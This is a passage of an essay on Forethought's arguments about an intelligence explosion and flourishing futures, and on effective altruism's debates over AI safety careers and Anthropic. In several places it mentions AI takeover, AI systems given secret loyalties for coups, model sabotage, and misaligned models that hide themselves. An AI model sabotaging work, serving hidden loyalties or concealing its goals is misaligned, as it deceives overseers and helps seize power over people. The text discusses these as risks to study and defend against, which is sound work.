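More research effort buys less new technology than these totals suggest. The easiest discoveries come first, and researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse allowed for both effects with a standard model from growth economics, and calculated that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century's worth of progress. The cautious case produces over three centuries' worth. In other words, ten million times the effort yields only about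 thirty times the usual speed. (Later in the paper they give the cautious increase as ten billion-fold, which contradicts their own table, but the lower figure is enough for the argument.)

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how hard such rapid change would be to live through by imagining that all the changes between 1925 and 2025 had happened in ten years. The United States would have dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. The difficulty arises because AI would speed up research without speeding up human thought, elections or treaty negotiations. If people also thought and acted ten times faster, the same history would simply happen sooner.

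The forecast assumes that AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, that companies devote a significant share of it to research, and that governments do not agree to slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse considered an intelligence explosion more likely than not this century and thought it might well begin within a decade. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that most superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) did not share his views. He had once doubted that the present was an especially important time, but changed his mind partly because, by his own informal tally, people who reasoned from the details of a technology had been right about COVID-19, solar power and AI. Wiblin reported that at least one of the paper's trends, the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, had since sped up.

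One objection is that research involves more than thinking. Drug trials take years, laboratories cost money, and a proper experiment on how childhood diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years however well it was designed. MacAskill and Moorhouse replied that the slowest fields do not set the average pace, and that mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance rapidly even if medicine did not. They also expected AI to design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. To be safe, they raised the increase they required to 10,000-fold, which the cautious case still exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

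The first reply supports the phrase "a century in a decade" better than it supports the worries that follow from it. A century of progress concentrated in mathematics and software would not produce large numbers of armed drones or factories in space. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, those depend on robots that can build more robots, a further step they call the industrial explosion. Other problems on their list, such as mass persuasion, need little more than software, so physical bottlenecks delay them less.

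### Why not leave it to better AI

The paper mainly argues against the view that, even if all of this is true, people should work only on alignment. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would take over and nothing else would matter, while people could ask an aligned one to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agreed that this reasoning is sensible for some problems. They saw little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI would soon do it far better, and they thought most preparation for nanotechnology could wait.

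But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and that group would then control the superintelligence that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, since AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some.

Other chances to act will disappear. Whoever holds office when superintelligence arrives will probably have won it years earlier, and treaties take years to negotiate. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, and the previous one had lasted almost 60 years. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one of them had won, it would have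 no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admitted that it would be "very challenging" to make a promise to share credible, and they hoped AI itself could help.

Excellent AI advice doesn't help officials who can't get it or won't listen to it. In 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. Changing procurement rules, training staff and building trustworthy tools would take time, and during an intelligence explosion a delay of a few months could matter a great deal.

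### The problems that alignment leaves open

Dictators need soldiers and officials, who can desert them. Replacing these people with AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill summarizes work by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar on two other routes to an AI-enabled coup: somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system, or a small group could keep for itself the AI that is best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Alignment would make a coup easier, because the plotters could rely on their AI systems.

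Digital minds are AI systems that might have experiences and interests of their own. Nobody knows what would make a machine conscious, and companies have reasons to make some products act as if they had feelings and to train others to deny having any. If these systems deserve rights, giving each copy a vote would hand power to whichever one copied itself fastest. Even if an aligned system served people willingly, people would still have to decide whether it was acceptable to create such a system.

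Forethought uses "AI character" to mean the traits that developers want a model to have. Some developers publish these in a document called a model spec or constitution. For example, a system might be told to obey both the American president and the U.S. Constitution, and then receive an order that seems to violate the Constitution. Its developers need to decide in advance how sure it must be before it refuses. They also have to decide whether it flatters its users or challenges them. Alignment research can help a system follow these decisions, but it can't determine what they should be.

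AI could also give anyone the equivalent of a team of expert lobbyists and marketers, even to promote a lie. People might respond by distrusting all arguments, including good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to improve public reasoning overall, and cited an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months. But a system that faithfully served its user could use the same skill to spread a conspiracy theory.

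Space governance sounds like the most remote of these problems. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so whoever first built self-reproducing industry in space could outgrow every rival without a war. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first settlers might also keep them indefinitely. Aligned AI would help its owner get there first, but it would not settle who should own the energy and star systems.

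Solving one of these problems can make another worse. A single international AGI project would reduce competitive pressure to neglect safety, but it would also concentrate enormous power in that project. Giving AI systems rights might give them less reason to rebel, but it could also rule out some methods of controlling them. Even people who care only about AI takeover therefore have reason to understand the other problems.

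### Survival and flourishing

Forethought's second main argument appeared in August 2025 in a series of essays called *Better Futures*. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, wrote the expected value of the future as a product:

expected value = S × F

S is the probability of surviving this century, where survival means avoiding any disaster that destroys nearly all of the future's value. Such disasters include a takeover by AI whose existence has no value, even if some humans live on. F, for flourishing, is how good the future would be if humanity survived, as a fraction of the best feasible future.

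In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill supposes that the chance of survival (S) is 80% and that the future, if we survive, is worth 10% of the best one (F), which he says is close to his own view. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the best one. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible would instead raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. The remaining 0.18 can be gained only by doing both. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival.

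The ratio between the two gains is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S). The first three rows below use MacAskill's numbers, and the last two are for a reader who is more pessimistic about survival and one who is more easily satisfied with the future.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
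| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

The argument therefore depends heavily on F, and 10% seems very low for a world that has escaped catastrophe. MacAskill thinks that even what most people would call a utopia could fall far short of the best possible future, much as a rich country today would have looked like paradise to a medieval peasant. One possible reason he considers is that a future's value may be the product of its scores in many separate respects. A future that scored 80% in each of ten respects would then total only about 11%. Someone who thinks a free, peaceful and prosperous world would already be nearly as good as possible should put F close to 1 and prioritize survival. Moorhouse later warned readers not to think of a low-scoring future as barren, since all the joy in it would be real.

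MacAskill also argues that flourishing is more neglected than survival, because people already badly want to survive. In the announcement, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill (2025) estimated that Americans would collectively pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of everyone's death. By contrast, few people care whether their distant descendants make a subtle moral mistake. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was unconvinced that self-interest offers so much protection, since people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into aging, which will kill most of them. MacAskill replied that people care much more about dying in the next ten years. Shah agreed that a high risk of extinction would require many people to fail badly at pursuing their own interests, but thought people often fail in this way when foresight is needed.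 David Mathers added that they need not be foolish, because if one lab holds back, a less careful lab may create the same danger.

A commenter called lilly asked why the series recommended nothing like the movement's existing work on vaccines and farm animals, which also makes the future better. JackM answered that longtermists doubt such work has predictable effects over thousands of years, while early decisions about AI or space might be permanent. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, however, Moorhouse wrote that longtermism was "rarely a crux" for him in choosing between Forethought's topics, because most could matter enormously within people's own lifetimes.

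### If takeover is likely

Seth Herd, who works full time on alignment, replied to MacAskill that the premise about survival was far too optimistic. He argued that people become more pessimistic the longer they study alignment, and that nobody who looked at the details could reasonably put the chance of disaster below 10%. Arepo wanted evidence for this pattern and suspected a selection effect, since people who find the arguments unconvincing tend not to make a career of alignment.

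MacAskill had already conceded that his argument fails for someone who thinks disaster is very likely. But it holds at higher risks of disaster than Herd's reply suggests. MacAskill's example assumes a 20% chance of disaster. With F at 10%, flourishing is still nine times as large a problem as survival if the chance of disaster is 50%, and the two problems are equal only when the chance of survival is also 10%.

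The comparison also depends on tractability, and MacAskill thinks flourishing is probably the less tractable problem. On his numbers, work on flourishing does as much good as work on survival if the same effort removes only one thirty-sixth as large a share of the problem, but no one has a reliable estimate of either share. He considers tractability the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

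Work on these problems could also do harm. JackM thought promoting flourishing was safer than promoting survival, since survival is good only if the future is good. Ben West, formerly of CEA, replied that this is much less clear for any actual proposal. For instance, he said, giving digital beings rights might protect them from abuse, but they would soon outnumber humans so greatly that humans would lose power.

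### From problems to projects

In 2025, critics could reasonably complain that these problems were too vague to work on. MacAskill wrote in *How to Make the Future Better* that his suggestions were not "deeply vetted" and that many would probably prove misguided or even harmful. But he argued that AI safety and pandemic prevention had also looked hopeless a decade earlier, and became practical because people worked on them.

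On March 26, 2026, he and Moorhouse gave a more specific answer in *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*. The newsletter version, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, describes eight projects, roughly in order of how excited they were about each.

| Project | What it would do | Forethought's involvement in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI character evaluation | Test models' traits and compare them with their published specs | Working on it |
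| Automated macrostrategy | Make AI better at strategy and philosophy, using new tests, training data and tools | "Very interested" |
| AI security assessment | Check models for sabotage and hidden loyalties | None stated |
| Deals with AI | Reward misaligned models for revealing themselves and helping with alignment | None stated |
| Tools for public reasoning | Rate public figures on the accuracy of their past claims, for example | None stated |
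| Tools for coordination | Help with negotiations and verify agreements without exposing secrets | None stated |
| Space governance institute | Study how AI and space policy affect each other | Running a research fellowship |
| Coalition of AI scientists | Organize researchers to refuse work for developers that cross agreed lines | None stated |

Some of these are specific enough for a founder to start work on. The organization for making deals with AI systems would never lie to them, would hold money in escrow for models that kept their side of a bargain, and would start with small deals to build a reputation. The coalition would need to act before AI can do its members' jobs, because after that a threat to quit would have little effect. Others are still mostly research questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse were much less confident about space than about the rest, since it might become important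 only late in an intelligence explosion. Colleagues at Forethought disagreed with parts of the list.

Work on two of the eight proposals had therefore started by the time the list came out, both at Forethought. According to Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson published two essays on AI character that month, but research on what character an AI should have is only a first step toward an independent body that tests it. One newsletter reader replied that he was already building tools for public reasoning. It is unclear whether anyone had founded an organization for the other proposals by late 2026.

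The space fellowship had three full-time scholars and was due to last six months. Moorhouse's reasons for it had already changed somewhat since the 2025 paper, which called for international agreements on who may claim resources in space. When a reader objected in April 2026 that a dominant power would ignore such treaties, Moorhouse agreed that nobody should expect them to hold. He saw more promise in other kinds of policy, and thought space governance was worth investigating because data centers in orbit might affect the development of AGI. But he did not think it should be "the next big cause in EA or anything like that".

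## The argument over whether AI work still needs effective altruism

By 2022, many people working on existential risk had started with effective altruism's general principles, moved on to longtermism, and only then decided to work on AI or pandemics. Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that funded longtermist community-building, doubted that others had to take the same route. She wrote a memo about this in July 2022 for people attending a retreat, and published a lightly edited version in June 2023 as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023). She presented it as her own hypothesis, not Open Philanthropy's position.

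### Recruiting without the philosophy

Zabel asked what she and her colleagues would do if they woke up without their memories and heard that new technology might soon wipe out humanity. They would try to recruit others to help, and she thought they would be unlikely to start by teaching those people EA and longtermism. They could simply say that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people was being reckless, which would be reason enough to act for anyone who believed it.

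She worried that the longer route put off people who find EA too utilitarian or too philosophical, and she noted that people with no interest in EA produce much of the value in global health and farm animal welfare. She also worried that it was dishonest for recruiters to introduce newcomers to an open search for ways to do good while expecting them to end up at one answer. She suspected that her colleagues overrated the EA route because it had worked on them and brought them people they liked.

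Zabel wanted only a "medium-sized reallocation" of effort for a few years, and she wanted the EA route to stay strong. The best evidence against her position was that in 2022 she knew of relatively few people working full time on AI or biological risks who had come to that work through the argument about existential risk alone. Some imbalance was to be expected because recruiters had mostly been using EA ideas, but she still found it surprisingly large.

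The commenter OllieBase asked what would have happened if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and just told people to give to excellent charities. The movement might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. Jelle Donders made an argument about adaptability much like the one Zach Robinson later made for CEA, and added that a person recruited only to prevent extinction has no particular reason to keep checking whether something else matters more. Arepo thought the slogan was misleading, because a nuclear war that killed 90% of humanity would also kill most of the people one loves, and the recruiters cared much less about that. On the other side, the commenter Vanessa was the kind of person Zabel hoped to reach. She had made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission but was not a longtermist and was unsure whether she counted as an effective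 altruist.

### How FTX and the AI boom changed the argument

Zabel drafted the memo several months before FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both events strengthened her case. In a note added in 2023, she wrote that visible progress in AI now seemed a stronger reason than all the others she had listed. She also thought EA might no longer make existential risk look less strange by associating it with helping the global poor.

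Organizations soon began to change their labels. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, pointed out that Zabel's team had replaced "longtermist" in its name with "global catastrophic risks", and that the Longtermism Fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. He guessed that concern about public relations explained nearly all of this. Zabel replied that PR was not her main reason, and cited the date of her first draft. Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can also denied that it was the main reason for his organization, and said that arguments like Zabel's had persuaded its researchers. David Moss of Rethink Priorities knew of no study that had tested whether the public preferred the new terms.

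Whatever the motive, Barnes thought the change had a drawback. If work on catastrophes is the best option only on longtermist grounds, and longtermism turns out to be false, an impartial altruist should switch to helping people or animals alive today, but someone who has heard only about catastrophes won't. He also anticipated Forethought's *Better Futures* essays, noting that a focus on catastrophes leaves out how good the surviving world would be.

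In March 2026, Matt Reardon, the former 80,000 Hours adviser, described how the two events had combined. He said EA was already becoming more professional, and its members increasingly agreed that AI mattered most. An AI safety organization hiring a bookkeeper had no reason to ask for a donation pledge or a vegan diet, so it made sense to try building a field separate from the movement. Then FTX failed, and that experiment became, in Reardon's words, "the only lifeboat in a storm". People had a reason to leave EA and somewhere to go at the same moment, so their leaving doesn't show whether they had stopped finding its ideas useful or had just become embarrassed by its name.

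### Reardon's fear of losing the goal

In May 2025, two months after 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI, Reardon's *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* (2025) described a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now said only that they worked on AI safety. He thought many of them were right to drop the label, since ties to a philosophy associated with scandal can make alliances harder to form. But AI safety is a means to a good future, and an organization that treats it as the goal loses its standard for judging which AI work is worth doing.

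Reardon thought this could happen without anyone deciding on it. An organization takes up modest, respectable questions to gain credibility, planning to use its influence against existential risk later. But it hires people who came for the modest questions, and there is always more influence to gain. He compared it to a politician who starts out idealistic, keeps compromising to stay in office, and never gets around to using the power.

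In the Forum discussion, one commenter distinguished three ways to fail. People may seek influence for so long that the moment to use it passes. Their values, or their organization's, may shift a little with every compromise or new hire. Or they may keep pursuing status, as people always do. This works well among effective altruists, who admire people who reduce existential risk, but badly in circles that admire something else. The commenter guessed that the last was the most common. Reardon thought all three were happening and reinforcing one another.

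The essay offers much more theory than evidence. It opens with a retreat of about 25 people, only three or four of whom were vegetarian or vegan. Reardon would have expected about 70%, but he labels the scene "fictionalized". His better example is BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI. A summary of AI risks in its curriculum covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before any catastrophic risks, and he had more than once met people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. That could be a failure of one course. Reardon did not think the movement had reached a crisis.

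His remedy was for people in AI safety to think occasionally about factory farming and explain why their own project matters more. He thought this would expose projects with no clear connection to preventing a disaster. One reader of *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* objected to his use of veganism as a sign of moral health, arguing that it is a very inefficient way to do good. Another thought short timelines were the root of the problem, since people who feel they have no time will defer to quick expert judgments and stop checking assumptions.

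Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, shared several of these worries but thought Reardon had misdescribed her organization by writing that it was "effectively saying the analysis is done". Koehler answered that 80,000 Hours had always needed a proxy for doing good, which used to be career changes in general and was now career changes that help AGI go well. Her team's internal strategy was to get readers to learn how transformative AI could be, adopt an EA mindset and move into better jobs. She expected to lose some readers by attempting all three, but she thought the alternative was people taking any job with "AI safety" in the name. She added that Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, had recently spent several weeks comparing problems such as AI-enabled coups, the welfare of digital minds and misalignment.

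This is a good answer to the charge that 80,000 Hours had stopped asking which AI work does the most good. It is a weaker answer to Reardon's complaint about comparisons between causes, because Bowerman was comparing one AGI problem with another. Koehler said she would love to see more research on which causes matter most, but she had also dropped an update to the website's article on building EA to spend more time on AGI.

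### Koehler's argument for EA

That September she made a fuller case in a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum, a recurring invitation-only meeting of people who lead or fund EA community-building. Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, explained that the view helped shape her own team's strategy but that she was not speaking for 80,000 Hours as a whole. Her argument runs as follows:

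1. Nobody yet knows which actions will make AGI go well, so people working on it must think for themselves and keep revising their plans.
2. AGI will raise new moral questions, and money, power and hype will tempt people to ignore them, so the work needs a movement that reasons in explicitly moral terms.
3. EA does both of these things at least fairly well, no existing community does them better, and a new one would probably fail or take too long to build.
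4. Therefore her team, and possibly other organizations focused on AI, should keep teaching EA ideas and encouraging people to join the EA community.

Koehler left out Robinson's argument that people might one day find something more pressing than AI. That argument is weaker if AGI is close. Koehler's own argument doesn't have this weakness, because she expects people to revise their plans about AI, and faster progress would force them to revise those plans more often.

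Koehler supported the first step by pointing out that researchers had only recently begun to worry about AI-enabled power grabs and were still working out what to do about them. She conceded that some areas, such as computer chip governance, now had clearer agendas. Eli Rose, who funded both AI safety and EA community-building at Open Philanthropy, agreed. He wrote that EA-style thinking about AI would be finished only if people had already found every consideration and line of work that could matter before AI systems make human researchers obsolete, which he found very hard to believe.

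Rose's reply shows that somebody must keep thinking about strategy, but not how many people need to. Koehler compared the effort to a startup that is still experimenting with its product, but startups also need people who can do a defined job well. Someone who tests models for a government institute may do excellent work without a view on digital minds or the distant future. The argument is most convincing for people who set research agendas, choose grants or run organizations, and Zabel would probably have agreed about them.

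For the second step, Koehler gave the example of whether AI systems should have rights, which common sense can't settle. She wrote that a movement can behave well without talking about morality, but mainly in situations people have faced before. Noah Birnbaum, the Chicago organizer, also replied that years spent in EA before moving into AI are some evidence that a person isn't just looking for power. An anonymous participant at the meeting had similarly noted that it can be hard to tell how altruistic people are from their AI work alone.

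FTX is the obvious counterexample. Bankman-Fried talked about doing good more than almost anyone in business, and Reardon later called FTX's display of EA symbols one of history's most brazen acts of "moral self-licensure". Explicit moral talk can help people resist temptation or excuse giving in to it. Koehler acknowledged Bankman-Fried in a brief aside in the memo but did not explain why EA would restrain people in AI companies better than it restrained him.

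### The alternatives to EA

Koehler compared EA with three other communities. The first was the rationalists, who are devoted to reasoning better and many of whom gather on the forum LessWrong. The second was the part of the AI safety field that developed outside EA and rationalism, such as academic labs and governance networks. The third was the School for Moral Ambition, a newer organization that encourages people to use their careers to do good.

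| Community | Equips people for new problems | Explicitly concerned with doing good | Comes up with new moral ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
| Rationalists | Yes | Less than with reasoning | Yes |
| Separate AI safety field | Very uncertain | Doubtful | Mostly no |
| School for Moral Ambition | Plausibly | Yes | Not yet |

These ratings are impressions, and Koehler warned that she did not know the other communities well. The row for the separate AI safety field matters most because people who leave EA usually go there. She thought the field's push to look professional discouraged both first-principles thinking and moral argument. She also said it would be reasonable to try to give the field more of EA's qualities. If that worked, AI safety might not need EA itself, as long as the field kept EA's habits of thought.

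It also matters whether EA teaches people to think this way or only attracts people who already do. One participant at the meeting believed that teaching EA concepts does little for anyone who is not already a "proto-EA", and that the benefit comes from finding and connecting such people. Koehler included the comment with her memo, along with a reply from someone who thought the teaching did more. If EA mostly finds people who already think this way, courses on AI could do the same job if they attracted the same people, but BlueDot's broad curriculum might not attract them.

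EA may also lose some of the flexibility that Koehler valued as it fills with people who work on AI. A commenter on Reardon's 2026 essay who worked on something else wrote that conferences had become less useful because few attendees could help with other subjects. The commenter also pointed out that Forethought's predecessor used to fund doctoral students from many fields, while Forethought concentrates on AI, and thought the people leaving were the ones best placed to notice if the movement had gone wrong. Reardon answered that specialists had always gained less from EA events than newcomers who were still choosing a field. But if specialists in other causes stay away, those newcomers will hear fewer arguments against choosing AI.

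### A talent program for Anthropic

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote the sharpest reply to Koehler, saying that "EA AI Safety is a talent program for Anthropic". Koehler had praised EA for keeping its methods and goals always open to renegotiation, and Elmore answered that it treated support for Anthropic as non-negotiable. She said 80,000 Hours had taught people that the way to help was to get a powerful job at an AI company or otherwise "play the game", and that young effective altruists were afraid disagreeing would make them look unsophisticated. She thought EA should fix this before it tried to grow.

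Part of the charge is documented. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, as it stood in 2024, suggests that some jobs at these companies may be among the best for reducing risk. A Forum member called Remmelt complained that the 80,000 Hours job board also listed jobs that helped the companies grow, including product engineering and IT support. 80,000 Hours took down one of the listings he had flagged and left most of the others. Senior people have also moved to these companies. Joe Carlsmith, who led a team at Open Philanthropy that studied how much was at stake in advanced AI, left for Anthropic and published a long explanation of his reasons. None of this shows that EA's views on Anthropic cannot change, since an open-minded person could consider the arguments and conclude that working there is best.

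Ben West, formerly of CEA, admitted that he too was often annoyed when effective altruists preferred the pay and status of the big AI companies, but said that in his experience they also did far more than their share of the "scrappy and unglamorous" work. He estimated that they made up less than 25% of a typical trust and safety team at a leading company, and more than 80% of the people on the scrappiest projects he had worked on. Elmore replied that she was concerned about the overall effect of training people in AI safety. She argued that there is plenty of useful technical work elsewhere in theory, but that in practice people are drawn to the companies, and their choices change the movement's culture.

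West and Elmore could both be right, because West was describing who works on a project and Elmore was describing where effective altruists go. Suppose company teams employ 400 people, 20% of them effective altruists, and ten small projects employ five people each, 80% of them effective altruists. The companies then have 80 effective altruists and the small projects have 40. Effective altruists do most of the unglamorous work, as West said, but two-thirds of them work for the companies.

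David Manheim wrote in the same thread that he had long thought it was a mistake to build EA as a single high-trust community of friends. He thought friendship had made people less willing to oppose the AI companies. Koehler expected a moral community to reward its members for doing the right thing when something else pays better. But if many of those members work at Anthropic or have friends there, the community may reward them for keeping quiet.

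### Who shapes AGI

The commenter calebp defended Koehler's view of EA by listing people he considered important in making AGI go well, among them Neel Nanda, Ajeya Cotra and Buck Shlegeris. He wrote that almost everyone he rated as a top contributor had EA-type values, even if many would not use the label. He admitted that knowing a lot of effective altruists probably biased his list. Another commenter, David T, objected that EA organizations decide which kinds of AI work are most valuable and steer their own people into them, so it is no surprise to find effective altruists there. Someone who thought the most valuable AI research was about jobs or cultural bias would list few effective altruists.

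A commenter called titotal objected that the people who build the models do the most to shape AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly split with EA after board members connected with it tried to fire him. calebp replied that he meant people with a positive influence. That clears up the misunderstanding, but much of titotal's objection still holds, since safety researchers with excellent values can't do much if nobody with authority over the models listens to them.

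Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 staff. Even if all of them were effective altruists, they would be a small minority in the companies titotal had in mind. Elmore's opponents could use this count to argue for sending more people there, though it is no reason to think the newcomers would gain control.

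### What the employment data show

Testing Elmore's claim would require knowing how many of the people EA brought into AI now work at AI companies, and in what jobs. The available counts don't record who came through EA. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that 620 people were doing technical AI safety work in September 2025, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. By that estimate, the three companies employed about 14% of the technical safety field, and Anthropic alone about 6%.

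The earlier estimate put 85 people at the three companies, or about 14% of the field, which would be a serious problem for Elmore's claim if the numbers were reliable. But Olson's count six months later put 373 people at the companies, including around 200 at OpenAI alone. Using that figure in the earlier estimate would raise the companies' share to about 41%. The counts probably differ more because of what each treats as safety work than because of hiring.

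Records of what people do after training programs come closer to answering the question. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones, had taken 446 fellows when it published *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. It reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded startups in the field. But it doesn't separate safety jobs at non-profits from those at Anthropic, which Elmore also objects to. *MATS alumni impact analysis* lists three earlier alumni who said in 2024 that they worked on making AI more capable. Two of them were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

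A rough check of about 650 people who had taken part in nine AI safety fellowships, including MATS, found around 30 (4.5%) at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. This suggests that the fellowships do not mainly supply people to make AI more powerful. The check does not show how many fellows joined the companies' safety teams, and many of the fellows may have had no connection to EA.

A better test would be to survey staff at AI companies, government institutes and non-profits about how they entered the field and whether they would have done so without EA. Repeating the survey every year or two would show how many move to the companies and how many leave over a disagreement. To test Koehler's claim about flexibility, researchers could follow people who came to AI through EA and people with similar skills who came through an AI course, and see which group changed its plans more readily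 when the evidence changed. Until someone does these studies, Rose's belief that effective altruists outperform others "person-for-person" at founding research agendas, calebp's list, West's percentages and Elmore's account of where people end up are all informed impressions.

The comparison would be harder than it sounds, because effective altruists built many of the alternative routes into AI. alejoacelas (2026), in *Maybe do the thing you wish CEA would do*, notes that BlueDot grew out of a group of effective altruists in Cambridge and that Kairos is a direct spinout of CEA. If these organizations succeed, as Zabel would have hoped, their success will show that their students don't need EA, but not that the field could have done without the founders. One participant at the 2025 meeting, whose comment Koehler published with her memo, thought the need for EA varied over time. People once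 had to be unusual to see that AI mattered. That is no longer true, but the participant expected EA to be needed again soon, when people have to choose what kind of future with AI they want.

In 2026 Reardon and Sarah Bluhm, who had worked on CEA's university groups team, founded the Network for EA Support & Training (Nest) to rebuild the route that Zabel had wanted recruiters to rely on less. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop*, Reardon (2026) says Nest will coach organizers at five to ten universities and hold three workshops. Organizers are supposed to ask important questions and supply missing background without pitching particular causes or jobs. Nest's groups would be useful for the comparison with AI courses, but Reardon doesn't plan to judge them by where their members end up working. He has said he would consider the project a failure if very few people went on to ambitious, useful work,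 but that otherwise he will judge it by whether their arguments against him impress him.

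## MacAskill's 2025 proposal for a wider AGI agenda

Koehler and Reardon wanted people who work on AI to keep effective altruism's habits of thought. In October 2025, MacAskill also proposed a new mission for the movement in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which he had first written as a memo for the same meeting as Koehler's. He urged effective altruists to make the transition to a world with AGI one of their main concerns, and to work on far more of its problems than AI safety covers.

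### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2023 Ben West, who was then running CEA, suggested that the movement's history came in waves. From about 2010 to 2017 it mainly lacked money, and it asked people to donate to global health charities. After that it mainly lacked talent, so it asked students and young professionals to change careers, often for the sake of the distant future. West thought another wave might be starting, because FTX's money was gone and AI safety was becoming mainstream. He imagined three forms it could take:

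- Effective altruists become political campaigners, and their typical project is a petition for a moratorium on AI.
- AI safety becomes a separate field, and effective altruists move on to stranger topics such as digital sentience.
- AI safety advocates leave, and the movement goes back to raising money for causes such as animal welfare.

West was not predicting any of these and was not sure there would be a new wave at all. MacAskill later compared his proposal to the one about stranger topics, though he wanted the movement to keep its old causes, including AI safety, and add to them.

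Häberli (2025), in *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, was more concerned with people who had stayed with the older causes. He thought many of them were implicitly assuming that AI would not transform the world. He argued that if AI was likely to do so within 10 to 15 years, everyone in global health and animal welfare should ask whether their projects would still make sense, but he was not telling them all to switch to AI safety.

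His example came from education. In a Nigerian trial of about 800 students, some studied English with a chatbot twice a week, and the evaluators judged six weeks of this equal to two years of typical learning. In Ghana, students who spent eight months with an AI math tutor on WhatsApp gained about five points on a 35-question test, while a control group gained about two. A quarter of the Ghanaian students dropped out of the study because they attended school irregularly, so the result may not hold for the children who most need help. When a commenter pointed out that such chatbots are very different from AGI, Häberli replied that his argument depended only on the weaker claim that AI would change the world significantly and fairly soon. If these tutors work, donors should reconsider older education programs whether or not AGI arrives.

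Someone who takes AI seriously can still have good reason to work on other causes. In the comments on Häberli's post, Vasco Grilo argued that the Shrimp Welfare Project, which tries to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, would still be extremely cost-effective if the world were certain to end in ten years. A project that brings benefits quickly passes Häberli's test as easily as one that influences AI. The projects most likely to fail it are slow ones, such as a campaign that depends on farms or schools in 2050 working much as they do today. In planning his own career, Patrick Hoang, a first-year college student, put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25% and preferred to train for the more likely case in which it comes later.

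### Three futures for the movement

MacAskill had noticed two attitudes to effective altruism that he thought were mistaken. Some people, particularly in AI safety, saw it as a legacy movement that could fade away. In their view, EA had shown them the importance of AI about ten years before everyone else, and having found their cause, they no longer needed a movement for exploring causes. Others wanted EA to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill suspected that some people used CEA's phrase "principles-first" as cover for this, though when David Reinstein asked for a prominent example, nobody in the thread gave one.

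MacAskill's alternative was for EA to build the AGI transition into its identity, as a major focus but "far from the only focus". The movement's usual list of causes has five entries, if one counts work on the movement itself. His illustrative new list has sixteen, and the additions include the rights of AI systems, AI-enabled coups and space governance. He compared the task to that of the Enlightenment thinkers, who helped to establish the institutions and culture of the modern era. He also set some rough targets:

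| What would change | Target |
|---|---|
| Content of EA courses | 30% or more on causes other than AI safety, pandemics, animals and global health |
| Public debate about EA online | About 50% on making the transition go well |
| People's main work | About 15% on the new causes at first, rising to 30% or more |
| People's plans | 50% or more thinking of moving to the new causes within a few years |

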